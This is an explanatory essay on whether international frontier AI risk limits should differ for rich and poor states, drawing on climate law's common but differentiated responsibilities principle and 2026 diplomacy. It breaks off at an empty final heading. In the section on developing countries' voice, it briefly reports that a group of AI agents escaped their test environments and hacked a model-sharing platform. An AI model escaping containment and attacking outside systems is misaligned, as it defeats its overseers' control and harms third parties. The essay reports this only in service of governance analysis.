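# Common but differentiated responsibilities applied to frontier AI risk limits

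## Frontier AI risk limits and the question of equal treatment

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of climate law under which all states must act against a shared danger, but their duties depend on how much they contributed to it and what means they have. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may also pose a shared danger, and governments have begun to discuss how much risk its developers should be allowed to take. If governments ever agree on limits, they will have to decide whether a poor country should face the same limits as the United States.

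### Frontier AI and AI catastrophe

A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas a chess program can only play chess. A model stops being "frontier" once stronger models arrive. Few countries can build frontier models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

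An AI catastrophe is harm from AI that crosses borders and kills or disempowers very many people. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports a UN panel's warning that AI might do catastrophic damage by itself or in the hands of people who misuse it. Most of the scenarios that worry governments involve one or the other. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary first published in Forbes, lists four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. Mass manipulation fits the definition least well, because it would count only if it left whole populations unable to govern themselves. Job losses and biased hiring software can do serious damage without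 being catastrophes in this sense.

These harms could cross borders because people can carry an engineered virus abroad, and anyone with a network connection can copy software to a foreign server. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent proposals for AI treaties and found that this is among the main reasons researchers give for wanting international rules. Another is competition, since states that fear falling behind may neglect safety. The review excludes global inequality, which the proposals do not directly address, along with effects on jobs and the environment. The treaty literature therefore covers where a limit might go in much more detail than whether it should be the same for everybody.

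### Three ways to write a limit

A risk limit is a rule on how much catastrophic risk an AI project may create. Lawmakers can state it as a probability, a capability or an amount of computing power.

A probability ceiling is the most direct form of risk limit. It might, for example, prohibit any project from creating more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors proposed a framework convention, described by Scholefield and colleagues, that comes close to this. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could until adequate controls became available. These levels are qualitative because there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a model will escape human control, especially before it is built. The declarations that governments signed in the autumn of 2026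 contain no numerical ceiling either.

A capability threshold restricts what a model may be able to do, for example by requiring developers to stop if their model could help a person with no training in biology to make a bioweapon. It is hard to test whether a model could do this. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology falls well short of making a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could actually make a bioweapon. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

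A cap on training compute limits the amount of calculation used to make a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A treaty proposed by the researcher Tolga Bilge would prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it, the chips come from a small number of suppliers, and more compute tends to produce a more capable model. But as programmers find more efficient methods, the same capability takes less compute, so a cap that nobody revises gets weaker every year. Another treaty, proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reset the cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think resetting it every couple of months would be better.

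Companies have mostly based their risk limits on capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all test for some dangerous capabilities and refer to them in their risk policies. GCSP describes a similar scheme at G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which scrutinises its models more closely as they cross defined thresholds. The companies set these rules themselves and can change them.

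Lawmakers have tended to use compute as a trigger for extra duties, not as a cap, so developers may continue past the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework use thresholds near 10²⁶, which the Korean rules combine with criteria for capability and social impact. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Bilge's prohibition would be much stricter than these measures, beginning at about a quarter of the compute at which South Korea's rules begin to single out a model.

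The choice of form also affects what "the same limit" means. If two laboratories stay under an identical compute cap, but one has strong security and a large team of safety testers while the other has neither, they obey the same rule but create different amounts of risk. Under a probability ceiling, the better-equipped laboratory could demonstrate a lower risk and might get permission for a run that the other would have to abandon. Rich countries are more likely to have the better-equipped laboratory. Either form of limit can therefore treat states identically on paper and still give them different freedoms.

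### Where international limits stand in December 2026

No binding worldwide limit on frontier AI exists in any of these forms. There have only been declarations and talks, most of them in the second half of 2026.

The United Nations provides the broadest forum. All 193 member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking suggests that many governments will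 want something in return for accepting a limit, though it does not show that they would reject one.

A smaller group went further in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is a joint appeal from the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa. The group asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not define the thresholds, and convening states is much weaker than stopping a training run. They also asked for stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

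The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". They promise a common framework for evaluating those models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. The companies that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training.

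The Paris text assigns responsibility to everyone involved in AI "based on their role", which distinguishes developers from policymakers but not rich states from poor ones. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the day after the signing, that the text also contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The UN panel estimates that the two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power, so even a strict version of the Call would not have covered most of the projects it was meant for.

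In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The content of the guardrails is unclear. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

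Guterres made the most ambitious request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for every country to put these into practice. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is a call for negotiations on what sounds like one standard for all, with help for countries that cannot meet it alone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

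Others in Bridgetown emphasized access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Neither position contradicts a common baseline, but setting a specific numerical limit for all countries could conflict with letting each one build and use AI on its own terms.

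### Two states and one training run

Must the same risk limit apply to a rich state and a poor state that are each considering the same training run? Suppose that the design, computing power and safeguards are identical, and that independent assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 in both cases, though real estimates would probably be less reliable. The model would speed up the rich state's economy, which already has enough doctors and teachers, while in the poor state it might bring decent medical advice to districts that have never had a doctor. If either run goes wrong, it endangers the same people around the world.

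The example is somewhat hypothetical, because very few poor states could carry out a frontier training run in 2026. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, and under Guterres's timetable states would write their framework by late 2027. Countries that cannot yet build a frontier model would be agreeing to rules that would affect them once they can.

One possible answer is to set the same risk ceiling and the same duties for every state. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, neither run may go ahead. Each state pays for its own testing, files the same reports and meets the same deadlines.

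Another option is to keep the ceiling where it is, so that both runs still stop, but divide the burdens unequally. The rich state pays for the poor state's testers and gives it access to safer models or to computing power. The poor state also gets more time to complete paperwork and set up institutions such as a regulator, but it may not start its run in the meantime.

The remaining answer is a differentiated limit. The rich state must stay below 1 in 10,000, while the poor state may go up to, say, 1 in 500, on the grounds that it has more to gain. If both states plan identical runs with a 1 in 1,000 risk, only the poor state may proceed. Its run would expose the people of the rich state to a risk that their own government was forbidden to take. It would also expose the people of every other poor country, whether or not they shared in the benefits.

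## What the climate principle makes common and what it lets differ

Climate law has given rich and poor states different duties since 1992. The treaties let a great deal differ, including who must cut emissions first and who pays, but they do not set a higher level of danger for poor states than for rich ones. A government that wanted a looser AI limit for poor states would probably cite climate law, but the comparison would help it less than one might expect.

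### From Rio to Paris

Governments first set out the principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, in Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (June 1992). Because states had contributed differently to environmental damage, they had "common but differentiated responsibilities". Developed countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". According to a later United Nations study, 178 states adopted the declaration, which is not legally binding.

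Two other parts of the declaration affect how large the differences can be. Under Principle 11, environmental standards should suit local conditions, since a standard that works in some countries may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing ones. Taken alone, this could justify laxer rules in poor states. But Principle 2 makes every state responsible for ensuring that activities under its control do not damage the environment of other states, and it contains no exception for poor ones. The natural way to reconcile the two is to give a poor country more freedom over pollution that stays within its borders than over pollution that crosses them.

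The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments negotiated at the same time, is a binding treaty. Article 3(1), in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits states to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and says developed countries should take the lead. Unlike Principle 7, the article does not mention who caused the damage. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes this to negotiators being more cautious because they were writing binding law. The United States also proposed amendments to make the principle merely a guide and to confine it to this treaty. The second aim is the important one for AI, because if the principle belongs only to the climate convention, developing states can cite it in AI talks as a good idea but not as law.

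The *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* set numerical emissions targets for 38 states and the European Community in its Annex B, but none for developing countries. Together, those with targets had to bring their emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A second round of targets for some states ran from 2013 to 2020, and governments have not agreed on a third. Rajamani writes that assigning duties by category of state proved unpalatable and led to the protocol's demise.

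The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of 2015 has no such list. Every state writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Under Article 2(2), states will implement the agreement in a way that reflects equity and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, "in the light of different national circumstances".

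That last phrase entered the negotiations in Lima in 2014, soon after a joint statement by the United States and China. Rajamani recounts that developed countries had wanted wording that recognised how much the world economy had changed since 1992, and developing countries had resisted. China and India could argue that the phrase changed nothing, because capabilities had always evolved. The United States could argue that a country's category would now change with its economy. Both sides could therefore sign, and the lists of 1992 and 1997 lost their central role.

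### Contribution and capacity

Principle 7 contains two separate reasons for asking more of some states: they contributed more to the harm, and they have more money and technology to reduce it.

For many countries, the two reasons lead to the same answer. Developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4%, according to figures Rajamani cites from the UN's climate science panel. Developed countries also have most of the means to cut emissions.

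But a state's contribution to the problem and its capacity to act don't always match. Russia, Ukraine and Romania had decades of heavy industry behind them but little money in the 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol kept them on its list of states with targets but allowed them "a certain degree of flexibility" in their other duties. Iceland is closer to the opposite case. Its national income is about $69,000 per person, compared with less than $700 in South Sudan, but its population is so small that its share of global emissions is tiny. Iceland would therefore have to do much more under a rule based on capacity than under one based on contribution.

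Contribution is also hard to define. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, notes that the climate treaties never list the criteria for a state's fair share. Negotiators have referred to historic emissions, current emissions, absolute totals and emissions per person, as well as to capabilities and stages of development. A country's rank can change greatly depending on the measure used. It can also change greatly over time. About 42% of all human greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation began came in the three decades after 1990, when some countries that had been poor at the time of Rio were growing fast.

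The choice between the two grounds also affects whether the recipient can count on the money. When a state pays because it caused the harm, it is settling something like a debt and the recipient can demand payment, whereas a state that pays because it can afford to is closer to a donor and may stop when its budget is tight.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court answered on 23 July 2025, and the United Nations circulated its answer as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but governments and national courts take it seriously.

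The Court accepted both grounds. In its view, the principle is about distributing burdens equitably, taking into account states' historical and current emissions, their present capabilities and their national circumstances. It described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. In the middle are countries that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a lot and have the means to act. The Court also said that the principle creates no new obligations but helps lawyers interpret those that states already have, including some outside the climate treaties.

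One of these is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court rejected some governments' argument that this duty covers only direct harm across a border and cannot apply to a problem caused by everyone at once. It accepted that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions over time and not from any particular source, but held that each state must still act because each contributes to the total.

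The duty requires due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to try to prevent harm, but it need not succeed. The law therefore expects more of states with more means. The Court quoted the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which wrote in 2001 that the care expected of a state with a well-developed economy and government differs from the care expected of a state less well placed. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information, or to act on it properly, may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures.

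The judges limited this leniency. Even a poor state must use whatever means it has, and its duties grow with its economy. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption". The required standard also rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

A standard of diligence that varies with a state's means can seem to give poor states a looser AI risk limit, because a state held to a lower standard of care can create more risk before it breaks the law. This is reasonable for oversights. A ministry without a laboratory will miss things that a well-equipped ministry would catch, and it would be harsh to blame it. Poverty is a much less convincing defence of a deliberate project. Forgoing a training run may mean giving up a great deal, but any state can do it, because it requires no laboratory or engineers. A government that has assembled enough computing power to train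 a frontier model also cannot easily argue that it could not afford to test the model.

The opinion does not deal with AI, so applying it to AI is reasoning by analogy. But its legal basis is broader than climate law. The Court traced the duty of prevention partly to its 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in a strait off Albania, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. A lawyer looking for a duty to prevent AI catastrophes would probably start with that judgment.

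### Two readings of the opinion

Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, thinks the Court resolved one long dispute and avoided others. She considers it a significant advance that the judges recognised historical emissions as a reason to treat states differently, given how little the treaties supported this. No climate treaty links past emissions to responsibility in its operative articles, and the phrase "historical responsibility" appears in only one decision, which the Mexican hosts of a 2010 conference presented to exhausted delegates as a final text.

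On due diligence, though, the Court wrote almost entirely about capabilities. Rajamani calls the omission of past contributions "telling". Including them would have raised awkward questions that remain open, such as whether contribution matters only for harm to shared resources like the atmosphere or also for harm by one state to its neighbour, and whether it matters for environmental problems other than climate change. Extending the contribution ground to AI would therefore go two steps beyond what the Court decided, first from climate to other environmental harm and then to technology.

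Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* reads the Court similarly but criticises it more harshly. It argues that the Court acknowledged history but gave practical weight to states' present means, and so treated today's inequalities between states as a neutral starting point, even though colonial extraction and early industrialisation helped produce them. If history has little effect on what states must do, poor countries will find it harder to claim climate finance as a matter of accountability, and rich countries can treat payment as discretionary help.

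The criticism is fair about the general duty to prevent harm, but not about the opinion as a whole. When discussing the Paris Agreement, the Court said that the standard for judging a state's climate plan varies with its historical emissions. It also treated financial assistance from developed states as a binding obligation, though it named no amount. A fairer criticism is that the Court never explained how much historical emissions should count. The Paris system doesn't settle this either. As Rajamani points out, each state explains for itself why its plan is fair, and the five-yearly review assesses only states' collective progress.

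### One temperature goal and many efforts

Under the Paris Agreement, states aim to hold global warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court treats 1.5°C as the primary goal. All parties share this goal, and countries that need to burn more coal do not get a higher temperature limit.

Almost everything else varies between countries. Developed countries should set targets for absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, whereas developing countries may move towards such targets over time. The parties recognise that emissions in developing countries will take longer to peak. Developed countries must provide money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming, and the agreement also covers help with technology and skills. The least developed countries and small island states have more latitude in the plans they submit. But the Court held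 that all the national plans together must be capable of achieving the temperature goal.

Paris therefore sets one limit for all countries and differentiates only the burden of meeting it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also divides the burden unequally, giving developing countries later deadlines. An AI agreement on the Paris pattern could require the United States to pay more and act sooner than a poorer country, but it would not let the poorer country train a riskier model.

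A single goal does not necessarily favour rich countries, either. Small island states and the least developed countries have contributed very little to warming and face some of its worst effects, and Global Observatory notes that they want rapid cuts everywhere. A looser temperature goal, adopted in the name of development, would have hurt many developing countries.

### Are emission allowances permissions to endanger others?

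A serious objection to this distinction is that climate law already gives countries unequal permission to endanger people abroad. Greenhouse gases harm people in other countries, so an allowance to emit is a permission to endanger them. Kyoto let Australia emit 108% of its 1990 level and Iceland 110%, while Germany had to come down to 92%. India and China had no ceiling. The 1992 convention's preamble anticipates that the developing countries' share of emissions will grow "to meet their social and development needs". If poor states may create more climate risk because they need to develop, the objection goes, they should be allowed to create more AI risk for the same reason.

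The Kyoto Protocol calculated a state's allowance for its first five-year period by multiplying the state's percentage target by its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, and then by five. A state that had emitted 1,000 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% could emit 4,600 million tonnes over the period. One that had emitted 50 million tonnes and had a target of 110% could emit 275 million. The largest past emitters therefore got the largest allowances, whatever their percentages. The targets above 100% for Iceland and Australia, both rich countries, are weak precedent for giving poor countries more lenient limits.

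*Cooperation Without Justice?* (Matthias Petel, Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes two ways of sharing out emissions. Governments could give every person in the world an equal allowance, or give more to countries that have emitted more in the past, which is known as grandfathering. The Court did not choose between them. If it had chosen equal shares per person, poor and populous countries would have been entitled to emit more than they do now, and rich countries much less.

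But either method divides a total. Climate scientists can estimate a global carbon budget, which Galvao Ferreira describes as the maximum cumulative emissions that would keep warming below an agreed level. If India emits a billion tonnes more and the United States emits a billion fewer, people in Vanuatu are in about as much danger as before. The Kyoto Protocol relied on this fact when it let states with targets trade parts of their allowances, adding to the buyer's allowance the same amount it subtracted from the seller's.

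Under the looser AI limit described earlier, nobody takes less risk to offset the poor state's run, so people in other countries face more danger than they would under a uniform ceiling. Governments might try to fix this by dividing a total probability of catastrophe among themselves, but a single failed run could do all the damage, whereas no single power station can use up the carbon budget.

The objection does succeed against the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol set no ceiling for developing countries, so it limited some states' emissions but not the world's total. It was a differentiated limit, at least for the years it covered. Governments that want a differentiated limit for AI can cite it, but states abandoned that model for the Paris Agreement, partly because developed countries refused to continue with it.

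The objection also has some force against the Paris Agreement, because its common goal is much firmer on paper than in practice. The first global review, in 2023, found that states were not collectively on track. Global emissions needed to fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. No body can reject a state's plan as too weak or unfair, so in effect states set their own allowances and hope that the total is small enough. Climate law therefore tolerates unequal permissions to do harm, and the defence of them is the claim that they fit within a total that is the same for everyone. A defender of looser AI limits would need to show that those limits fit within such a total.

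### Which ground carries over to AI

So far, very few countries have contributed most of the risk from frontier AI. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and their companies build most frontier models. The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions target for China, but China would be near the top of any list of contributors to frontier AI risk.

The leading states' contribution to AI risk is less clear than states' contribution to climate change. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, but a training run that ended without disaster in 2023 leaves no comparable stock of danger, because the chance that the run itself would go wrong has passed. It may still leave a model that people can misuse, methods that make the next dangerous model cheaper to build, and rivals in a hurry to catch up. These add to the risk, but nobody can total them or divide them between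 states as scientists do with tonnes of carbon.

This also weakens an argument that is powerful in climate talks. Rich countries used up much of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon safely, so poor countries can argue that they should get most of what remains. Past AI projects did not use up a stock of safe risk in the same way. If the United States took a reckless gamble and was lucky, that is a reason to make it pay for safety now, but it does not make the next gamble any safer for the rest of the world.

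Capacity is easier to carry over to AI. The means to reduce AI risk include money, chips, skilled testers and secure data centres, and it is possible to find out roughly who has them. The legal basis is also broader, since the International Law Commission tied the expected degree of care to a state's resources for hazardous activities in general. Capacity also covers states that contribution would miss, such as Norway, which is not among the leading states in frontier AI but could afford to fund evaluators in countries that have none. Hardly any state has contributed heavily to AI risk but lacks the means to reduce it, because building frontier models is so expensive.

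Both grounds therefore support asking more of the leading states, and capacity also supports asking something of other rich states. Neither is a good reason to let a poor state run a riskier project. A dangerous model is no safer because the state building it has a clean record, and a training run is more dangerous when testers and security staff are scarce. That shortage is a reason to help the state and, if anything, to be more cautious until the help arrives. The argument for a looser limit has to come from need, meaning how much more a poor country stands to gain. The climate convention recognizes need through a right to promote sustainable development, but under the Paris Agreement a country with that need gets more time and money while the temperature goal stays the same for everyone.

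## Who has asked for differentiated responsibilities in AI, and for what

Developing countries and civil society groups have begun to cite common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in talks on digital technology and AI. Most want money, technology and a say in the rules, and some researchers have proposed duties that vary with a country's level of development. None has explicitly asked to be allowed a higher risk of catastrophe, though a few governments object to strict regulation in ways that could lead to that.

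### Money and technology

On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), where governments had agreed in 2003 and 2005 to spread the benefits of digital technology. After the Assembly adopted the review's outcome document by consensus, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the group regretted that the document did not explicitly mention common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). It considered the principle well established in the UN and especially relevant to digital change, and argued that omitting it overlooked countries' unequal capacities and resources.

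The group's other complaints show what it hoped to get from the principle. It wanted a more ambitious text on financing to close digital divides and concrete recommendations from a new financial task force. It thought the document understated how sanctions restrict access to technology. It had also asked, unsuccessfully, for reports on how automation and AI affect jobs. The group did not mention frontier models or how much risk they may create.

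India had made the same complaint more sharply before the adoption. Its representative called the omission a "dangerous precedent" that India would oppose in future negotiations. India wanted predictable finance on easy terms and effective technology transfer, and objected that the document mostly left both to later assessments. Drafters of a treaty on AI risk limits should therefore expect an argument about CBDR, although India has not explained what the principle would require of such a treaty.

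The United States delegate opposed even the modest help in the document, dismissing a planned AI fellowship and research programme as more bureaucracy. The delegate also objected to language on a right to development.

Two civil society coalitions applied the principle to AI directly in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) puts their membership at 45 and 26 organisations. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published their joint statement in full. Its five demands include applying CBDR in international AI cooperation and creating a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", that researchers from developing countries could use. The coalitions argue that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI, while a few companies and countries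 capture most of the value. They add that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from South to North and leave developing countries less able to build their own systems. They want "global commitments to underwrite" AI infrastructure and models that people in the South would lead.

This is a demand for money. It rests on something like the contribution ground in climate law, except that the contribution is to inequality rather than to catastrophic risk. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes the principle as one between developed and developing countries. But the coalitions name both Chinese and American companies as dominant, so China might have to pay under their version, although Iraq had spoken on China's behalf in December.

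The coalitions want stricter rules for dangerous systems. They ask AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before it is fully proven. They also want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. They request no exemption for developing countries, although they reject a "one-size-fits-all" approach to data crossing borders. The moratorium addresses human rights rather than catastrophe, and the coalitions don't specify what limits should apply to the models that the new money would pay for. Still, because their statement endorses precaution, it would be strange to read it as a request for riskier projects.

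The Global Digital Justice Forum returned to the subject on 9 July, in a session at the WSIS Forum in Geneva. The panel included a Brazilian diplomat at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and researchers from South Africa. The organisers concede on the session's page (ITU, *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities*, 2026) that in digital cooperation the principle "may just be an analogy", but predict that "today's analogy is tomorrow's constitutionalism". They note that developing countries have also argued for it in talks on biodiversity and development finance. They asked the panel basic questions, including what the principle would mean in this field and whether a few specific issues could be starting points while governments are so divided.

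The analogy is weakest on risk. The organisers say that AI could affect everyone for better or worse, but they base the different treatment on developing countries' exclusion from the digital revolution, not on who causes the danger or who can reduce it. Exclusion is a good reason to give a country investment and access to computing power, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should do what to prevent a catastrophe.

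An earlier proposal, in Ray's *Common but Different Futures* (2022), stayed closer to the original principle. Ray recommended reviving an overhauled CBDR for AI's greenhouse gas emissions. She pointed out that the United States had 39.5% of the "availability zones", or clusters of data centres, of four large cloud companies. Her proposal would affect who takes responsibility for AI's carbon footprint, but would not address the risk from the models themselves.

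### A say in the rules

By September 2026, governments were discussing catastrophic risk much more openly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 mentions of AI among the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council of a danger that "none can contain alone". This would have been a natural occasion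 for developing states to ask for a different risk limit if they had wanted one.

Developing countries have mostly asked to help write the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had little part in creating, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records similar points from other leaders in the General Assembly. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have the opportunity to shape AI's rules because AI will affect every state. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted a role for Africa and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. The Congolese prime minister,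 Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also brought up minerals, including cobalt, and supported a proposed fund for capacity-building. AI hardware depends on such minerals, which could give these countries some bargaining power.

Guterres compared AI with climate change that week and concluded that developing countries should have an equal voice on both. He did not propose that they have different duties from other countries.

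The demand for a voice came up again on 25 November, when a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Russia introduced the draft, which covers non-military AI in development, and that the United States and the European Union objected to it. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. An invitation is of little use to a government that cannot pay for a delegation or expert advisers.

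None of this determines where a risk limit should be. Developing states with more influence might use it to loosen a proposed limit, or to tighten one if they thought the leading states were risking everyone's safety. They may also have less influence than they hope for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", and a UN vote would not by itself bind American developers.

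### Duties that vary with development

The most detailed proposal for unequal duties is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and the other contributors came from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The proposal therefore represents the views of experts and is not a negotiating position of the Chinese government.

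The contributors complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have almost no influence on decisions. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all seven major recent initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had taken part in none. Rich countries write the standards early, and latecomers pay to meet them. The contributors want each country's responsibilities to depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation", which presumably means the quality of its institutions. They also want development banks to set up AI funds, and they suggest debt relief for countries that meet targets for building skills.

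The contributors cite CBDR in the climate convention and "special and differential treatment" at the WTO as precedents for unequal duties. The WTO treatment often includes more time to carry out an agreement. Citing it is the closest any of these groups comes to asking for later deadlines, and the contributors don't suggest specific ones.

Elsewhere they argue for uniformity. They warn that a regulatory gap in any country or region could grow into a global risk, and call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. They see it as a problem that countries interpret safety thresholds differently and lack common baselines and red lines. They want countries to be able to act together quickly to suspend hazardous research or halt a deployment if a catastrophe threatens.

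Taken literally, these positions conflict. If a country's duties depend on its level of development, and one of those duties is to keep frontier models below a safety threshold, then the least developed country gets the loosest threshold. The contributors would then be recommending the safety gap they warn about.

On a more sensible reading, only governments' responsibilities would differ between countries. In the passage that proposes differentiated responsibilities, the contributors also give "technologically leading developers" the job of assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and they want the people affected to have an effective right of supervision. If the duty to assess belongs to the developer, a company that trains a frontier model in Kenya must test it as thoroughly as a company in California. The two governments could still have different duties to file reports,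 pay into funds and set up institutions. A country with no frontier developer could do less of this without allowing a dangerous training run, because no such run would be taking place there. Read this way, the positions are consistent, and they resemble the Paris Agreement's combination of a common goal and unequal burdens.

But this reading leaves gaps, because people can misuse a model in a country that has never trained one. Someone might download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and remove its safeguards in a country where the regulator has few staff. The original developer's assessment might not cover the altered version. The contributors recommend shared testing tools and long-term training for regulators, which would help, but they do not explain who should do a weak regulator's work in the meantime.

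The word "leading" creates the other gap. A developer two years behind the best companies may build a model as capable as the ones that alarm governments today, but it would not be considered a leader by then. If only leading developers have to assess the risks, that developer might escape the duty. Basing the duty on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's rank would avoid the problem.

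### Has anyone asked for a looser risk limit?

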